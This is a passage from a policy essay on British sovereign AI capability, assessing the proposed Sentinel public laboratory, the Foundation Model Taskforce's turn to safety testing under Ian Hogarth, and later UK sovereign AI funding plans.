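The calculation covers only the final training run. Companies also use compute for experiments, failed runs and producing training data. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But companies also use many of their chips to serve customers, which a public laboratory could largely avoid.

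Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Companies keep many of their best methods secret, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage. A British team could use 10^26 operations and still get a much worse model than Anthropic did. With 30,000 modern chips and experienced staff, it could probably train a strong model some way behind the best, so hiring those staff would matter at least as much as buying the chips.

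### Whether the state could run it

Clark told Congress that the clearest way to learn to train very large models was to work at a company, and that governments and universities lost talent as a result. Phillips and his co-authors wrote that a "business-as-usual public lab will fail", and that the government should legislate if the lab's leader needed more freedom. They also wanted to protect the other AI spending they proposed from Treasury business cases, which require people to know in advance what research will discover.

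Parliament was willing to grant such freedoms to ARIA, but they might not have been enough for Sentinel. ARIA mainly funds other people's research, while Sentinel would have had to hire hundreds of scarce engineers and run a very large computer. Mila is better evidence that a publicly funded institute can attract excellent researchers, but it has never run a laboratory the size of DeepMind.

Air Street Press questions the state's ability as a buyer, saying that General Dynamics could waste more than £5 billion of public money on Ajax, an armoured vehicle, while new defence companies compete for small contracts. GPUs are much easier to buy because they are standard products that many other customers have already tested. The state is more likely to err by buying them slowly and then keeping them too long. Macon-Cooney and colleagues were willing to rent computing time to reach exascale within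 a year, and warned against saving money through long contracts in a field that changes so fast.

Electricity would limit a very large laboratory more than one of the size they had in mind. In *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (July 2025), the Tony Blair Institute found that Britain was unlikely to reach its target of 6 gigawatts of AI-ready capacity by 2030 because of planning delays, a congested grid and expensive power. A site like Colossus 2 would use nearly a sixth of the 6 gigawatts, while 30,000 GPUs would use less than 1%.

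### An open-source laboratory instead

The Tony Blair Institute, which published the plan for Sentinel, no longer thinks Britain should compete at the frontier. MLex's *UK should focus on AI deployment, not model training* (2025) summarises a report by the institute as saying that Britain should leave training frontier models to the United States, China and the Gulf states and try to lead in using AI. In March 2026, the institute's *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) called proposals for a sovereign equivalent of ChatGPT "a mistake" because of the scale and capital required.

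It proposed a UK Open-Source AI Lab, which would grow out of the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a government team that builds AI tools for the public sector. A small technical staff and visiting fellows would adapt open models for fields such as health and science, build tools for departments to share, and maintain important open-source software. The laboratory would report to the AI minister or to the chief AI officer in No. 10. It would cost far less than Sentinel and could start sooner, using staff the government already employs.

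The economic case for a laboratory that adapts open models is good, although the institute supports it with the £46.5 billion that open-source software contributed to the British economy in 2020. Little of that can have come from AI models. The institute's commentary does much less to answer Phillips's worry about who controls the most powerful systems. The institute accepts that open models are unlikely ever to surpass the best closed ones. If a company builds AGI and keeps it closed, such a laboratory will have no say in what happens to it.

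It would also depend on whoever trains the open models. Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister and Meta executive, said in City AM's *UK is of 'marginal relevance'* that the leading ones "are now all Chinese". This did not trouble him, because Britain could run them on its own machines and customise them as it liked. Clegg has invested in a new Paris laboratory that is exploring alternatives to language models, so he has some reason to think ownership of today's models matters little. Nobody can take back a model that Britain has already downloaded, but its makers can keep the next one private. Britain would then have to use an ageing model or train its own. Training an open model for others to adapt might be a better use of £1 billion a year now than trying to catch up with the largest companies.

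Britain could also afford more by sharing the cost with other countries. Chatham House suggests that Britain's Sovereign AI Fund back British, European and Commonwealth open-source developers, to create shared capability that no single ally could pay for. On the terms worked out above, four countries each spending £1 billion a year could have about 120,000 GPUs, a little over half as many as Colossus 1. Each country would also want a say in what the laboratory trained. Macon-Cooney and colleagues expected allies to take time to agree, so they wanted Britain to launch Sentinel alone and let others join later. Britain would then have had to pay the early costs itself and build something good enough that other countries wanted to join.

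## What the government built instead

When Phillips and his co-authors proposed Sentinel in June 2023, the British government had already set up a smaller body. Ministers first said its job was to build national capability in foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. By September its staff were mainly preparing to test models that companies had built.

### From sovereign capability to safety testing

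The UK government announced the new taskforce in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its foreign and defence policy, which RUSI's *How Refreshing?* dates to 13 March 2023. Ministers wanted experts from government and industry to "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models" and to advise them directly. The government's idea of sovereign capability was looser than what Phillips wanted. Under its policy of "own, collaborate, access", Britain could own a technology, develop it with allies or secure reliable access to someone else's. Ministers did not choose among these options for foundation models, and asked the taskforce to propose its own mission.

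Some people hoped the taskforce would build a British model. Adrian Joseph, BT's chief data and AI officer and a member of the AI Council, had told MPs in February that the country should have "its own national investment in large language models", Tech Monitor reported. Mike Wooldridge of the Turing Institute welcomed the taskforce as a first step towards sovereign AI, which the institute had advocated for a year.

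On 24 April, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, promised the Foundation Model Taskforce £100 million to build "sovereign capabilities" and encourage wide use of safe and reliable models. The UK government announced the funding in a press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. The Taskforce would spend it on infrastructure for the models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. It would also help steer the separate £900 million for public computing. Buying AI mostly for hospitals and schools would hardly put Britain in an AI race, though some people who worried about AI risk thought the country was paying to join one. Donelan already thought that safety and reliability were the greatest capability Britain could develop.

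Safety became the Taskforce's main job over the summer. On 7 June the government said it would host a global summit on AI safety, and later that month it made Ian Hogarth the Taskforce's chair. Sunak still spoke of leadership in both "AI safety and development" in the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. In early September the Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce.

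Hogarth explained the change to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September (transcript in *Large language models*, 2023). He said the Taskforce's core objective was "state capacity", meaning enough expertise inside government to understand the technology and set limits on it. Academics had led earlier fields such as fertility treatment, so the state could draw on public knowledge when it regulated them. But leading AI researchers had moved to companies, which assessed the safety of their own models. Hogarth thought these companies had made an honest effort, but that the arrangement could not last as the technology grew more powerful. His team would therefore run its own tests, starting with whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

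Sunak had told Hogarth to build a research team quickly. When Hogarth arrived, the department had one person with a background in machine learning, who had left a PhD to advise Donelan. Eleven weeks later he had ten people with experience at the frontier of AI, although companies could offer such researchers ten times the salary. His advisory board included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. Hogarth wanted AI researchers to work with officials who already understood cyberattacks and biological weapons, because companies had been trying to judge these dangers largely without those officials' help.

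Hogarth had not formally given up the April aims. He told the peers that he still wanted to apply AI to public services but was tackling the security risks first, because start-ups that try to do everything at once tend to achieve nothing. He also raised the narrower sovereignty question of whether officials should feed sensitive taxpayer data into a model run by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, or into one that the government controlled, but he offered no plan to build a government-controlled model.

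A group of AI Council members had envisaged a broader body. Their April briefing, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues, 2023), listed seven jobs for a national capability: testing models, encouraging responsible research, helping British firms grow, promoting adoption, supporting open research, working with allies and securing access to AI for national security. By September, Hogarth was concentrating on testing models and on national security risks.

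Several people at the Lords hearing thought this too narrow. Baroness Harding pointed out that the advisory board had no ethicist, and doubted that AI researchers alone could design safeguards. Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who had led the council's briefing, asked why national security work did not belong in the Ministry of Defence. He also warned that a central team of specialists absorbs expertise quickly but struggles to spread it to the departments that need it. In Hogarth's defence, he had been in the job for less than three months and had a summit to prepare. But Lawrence's warning applies to any central AI laboratory, including the one Phillips wanted.

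In November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit, the government turned the temporary Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute and confirmed testing as its main work. It renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI can tell ministers that a model is dangerous, but it is not a regulator and cannot stop a company from releasing the model.

### What £100 million could buy

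Lawrence told the Lords that the £100 million was meant to last five years. The government had called it initial funding, so more could follow. Spread evenly, it came to £20 million a year. That was about a fiftieth of what DeepMind had been spending annually, and about 0.3% of Lawrence's figure of roughly £7 billion a year for UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder.

| | The March 2023 paper | The Taskforce in September 2023 |
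|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Build frontier AI under democratic control | Test companies' models and bring expertise into government |
| Money | About £1 billion a year, if DeepMind is the guide | £100 million, over five years by Lawrence's account |
| Compute | Machines to match the leading American laboratories | A say in how the separate £900 million was spent |
| Trains frontier models | Yes | No, though its staff may adapt existing ones for tests |
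| Answers to | The state, with research choices left to its leader and an advisory group | The prime minister and the technology secretary |

Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the British company Stability AI, told the same hearing that GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to train and develop. One such model would have used most of the Taskforce's budget. The whole budget could instead have bought about 3,000 chips at the price Anthropic suggested to the American government. Ministers spoke of sovereign capability, but the budget was already too small for a frontier laboratory when Hogarth arrived.

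It did not rule out a more modest model. Brooks said that the government of Abu Dhabi had just paid for the most powerful open language model yet, which rivalled GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and that France had put €40 million into open-source AI. Brooks worked for a company that made open models and was asking ministers for similar support, but his examples show that governments were already funding models of their own. Abu Dhabi's was roughly a generation behind GPT-4. A British equivalent might have been useful for taxpayer data, but Hogarth would have learned little from it about the dangers of the newest models, which he could study only if the companies let him.

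The Taskforce was easier to hold to account than a company. Peers questioned Hogarth, its unpaid chair and an investor in AI companies, about his conflicts of interest. He said he had reviewed every investment with the department's most senior official and was selling those that overlapped with the job. The committee's chair suggested that the department publish the details. But this accountability covered only the testers, and peers could not make the companies change a model if the tests went badly.

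### Whether the paper had any influence

Phillips called for a British push into frontier AI in the same month that ministers announced one, but the dates make it unlikely that his paper had much influence on their decision. The Refresh came out on 13 March, and the earliest firm date for the paper is 21 March, when Clark summarised it. Phillips mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March, but people in the field had expected that model for months, so he could have written the passage before its release. Even if he published a week or two before the Refresh, ministers and officials would have needed longer than that to agree on a new body and write it into a national security strategy. He could have made the argument to former colleagues in private, but the paper is not evidence that he did.

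Ministers also had other advice that pointed the same way. The AI Council had sent them its memo on national capability in December 2022, and Lawrence told the Lords he had first tried to advise on the subject in September. Joseph had made his case to MPs in February. The council has a stronger claim than the paper to have influenced the Taskforce, because its job was to advise ministers and its memo reached them three months before the announcement, but that claim still rests on timing. In the April press release, the ministers said they had modelled the Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, and they did not credit any outside proposal.

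Phillips does not seem to have claimed any credit either. His Spectator article of 28 October 2023 discussed the Taskforce at some length without mentioning the March paper. His author's note lists his time in No. 10 and his work on the Blair-Hague report, but no role in the Taskforce. Writers normally disclose that they work for a body they are assessing, so he probably had no formal post there in October. He could still have advised it informally, or one of his co-authors could have had a role.

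His second proposal, Sentinel, resembles the later Taskforce much more closely. In the Blair-Hague report, Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted the state to recruit from frontier companies and test the most capable models, and Hogarth was soon doing both. But the government had announced its safety summit six days before they published, so it was already moving in that direction. Hogarth had also been writing about the dangers of AGI that spring. He and Phillips both used the phrase about companies marking their own homework, but it is too common to be a sign of influence, and Hogarth used it in September, six weeks before Phillips's article.

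Macon-Cooney and colleagues wrote that the Taskforce's lead "must report directly to the prime minister". But the government had planned since March for the Taskforce to report to both the prime minister and the technology secretary, and Hogarth described the same arrangement in September. They also asked for an urgent review of the Taskforce's £100 million, which they considered too little, but Phillips was still giving that figure in October. They wanted the Taskforce to spend its first phase looking for opportunities, and warned against fixing a precise mission too soon, but Hogarth settled on national security risks within weeks. He had little choice, because a summit was due in November and a team of ten could not have explored much else.

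The government did dissolve the AI Council, as Macon-Cooney and colleagues had urged, and by September Lawrence was speaking of his time on it "when it existed". That too may be a coincidence, since a new department with a new taskforce had its own reasons to drop an old committee.

The evidence suggests that the March paper did not lead to the Taskforce. Phillips and Hogarth saw the same problem, that companies had the expertise and the state did not, and by then so did many people around the government. But the two men favoured different remedies, and ministers chose the cheaper one.

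In October, Phillips thought the government had done "a decent job of being ahead of the curve" by calling the summit. But he believed that Hogarth had a harder task than Kate Bingham, who had led the Vaccine Taskforce, because in 2020 everyone agreed that the country needed a vaccine. In 2023 governments did not agree that AI was a serious risk, let alone that they should regulate its development. Phillips wrote that concern about the speed of progress had led ministers to create the AI Taskforce, in the hope of learning what to do about superintelligence. That describes the Taskforce under Hogarth well, but it does not fit the April announcement, in which ministers talked mostly about productivity and public services.

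Phillips thought companies' own tests came too late to slow the race, and government testing has the same weakness unless the testers get access during training. But an official tester is more independent than a partner the company picked.

### Sovereign AI since 2025

The language of sovereign capability returned in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Matt Clifford wrote for Keir Starmer's government in January 2025. He proposed that Britain expand its public AI computing at least twentyfold by 2030, and the government agreed. Clifford, the chair of ARIA, had advised ministers on the Taskforce while they looked for a permanent chair, and had been one of Rishi Sunak's two representatives for the Bletchley summit.

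The complete Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, including the 168 from its first phase, and twenty times that would be about 109,000. That is more than three times what Macon-Cooney and colleagues asked for in 2023, but about half of what Anthropic has at Colossus 1. On the assumptions used earlier for 30,000 chips, a machine that size could do a training run of 10^26 operations in about four weeks. By 2030 Britain could own enough hardware to train a model like the leading ones of 2026. But the government is expanding a service that many researchers share, and its plan does not fund a public laboratory with a team to train such a model. The plan would deliver much of the 2023 paper's first recommendation, the supercomputers, but not its third.

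Clifford also proposed a unit called UK Sovereign AI, which would work with private companies to give Britain a larger stake in frontier AI. The Sovereign AI Fund of 2026 continues this approach. According to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, Sovereign AI will act as an early customer for companies whose products are past early research but still unproven. One part of the competition, run with the National Cyber Security Centre, covers technology for testing whether AI agents are secure. The scheme is close to what ministers promised in April 2023, including the sum and the focus on public services. It could help British firms through a difficult stage, since many buyers want a product that someone else has already used. But the fund does not pay for a publicly run frontier laboratory. As a customer, the state can choose between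 suppliers but has little say in what they train.

The government has now committed £2 billion in pursuit of AI sovereignty, according to *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, a policy brief from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme. That would have funded a laboratory with DeepMind's 2023 budget for two years. The brief defines sovereignty as a country's capacity to develop, control and govern AI according to its own priorities, which is broad enough to cover data centres, start-ups and AISI. Phillips's version was stricter, because it required the state to build frontier AI itself.

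Andy Burnham's government has since set up its own AI taskforce, and it is unclear whether this will lead to a public laboratory. The taskforce's budget will probably be a better guide than its stated purpose, because the 2023 Taskforce changed its purpose within five months and never had the money to train a frontier model.
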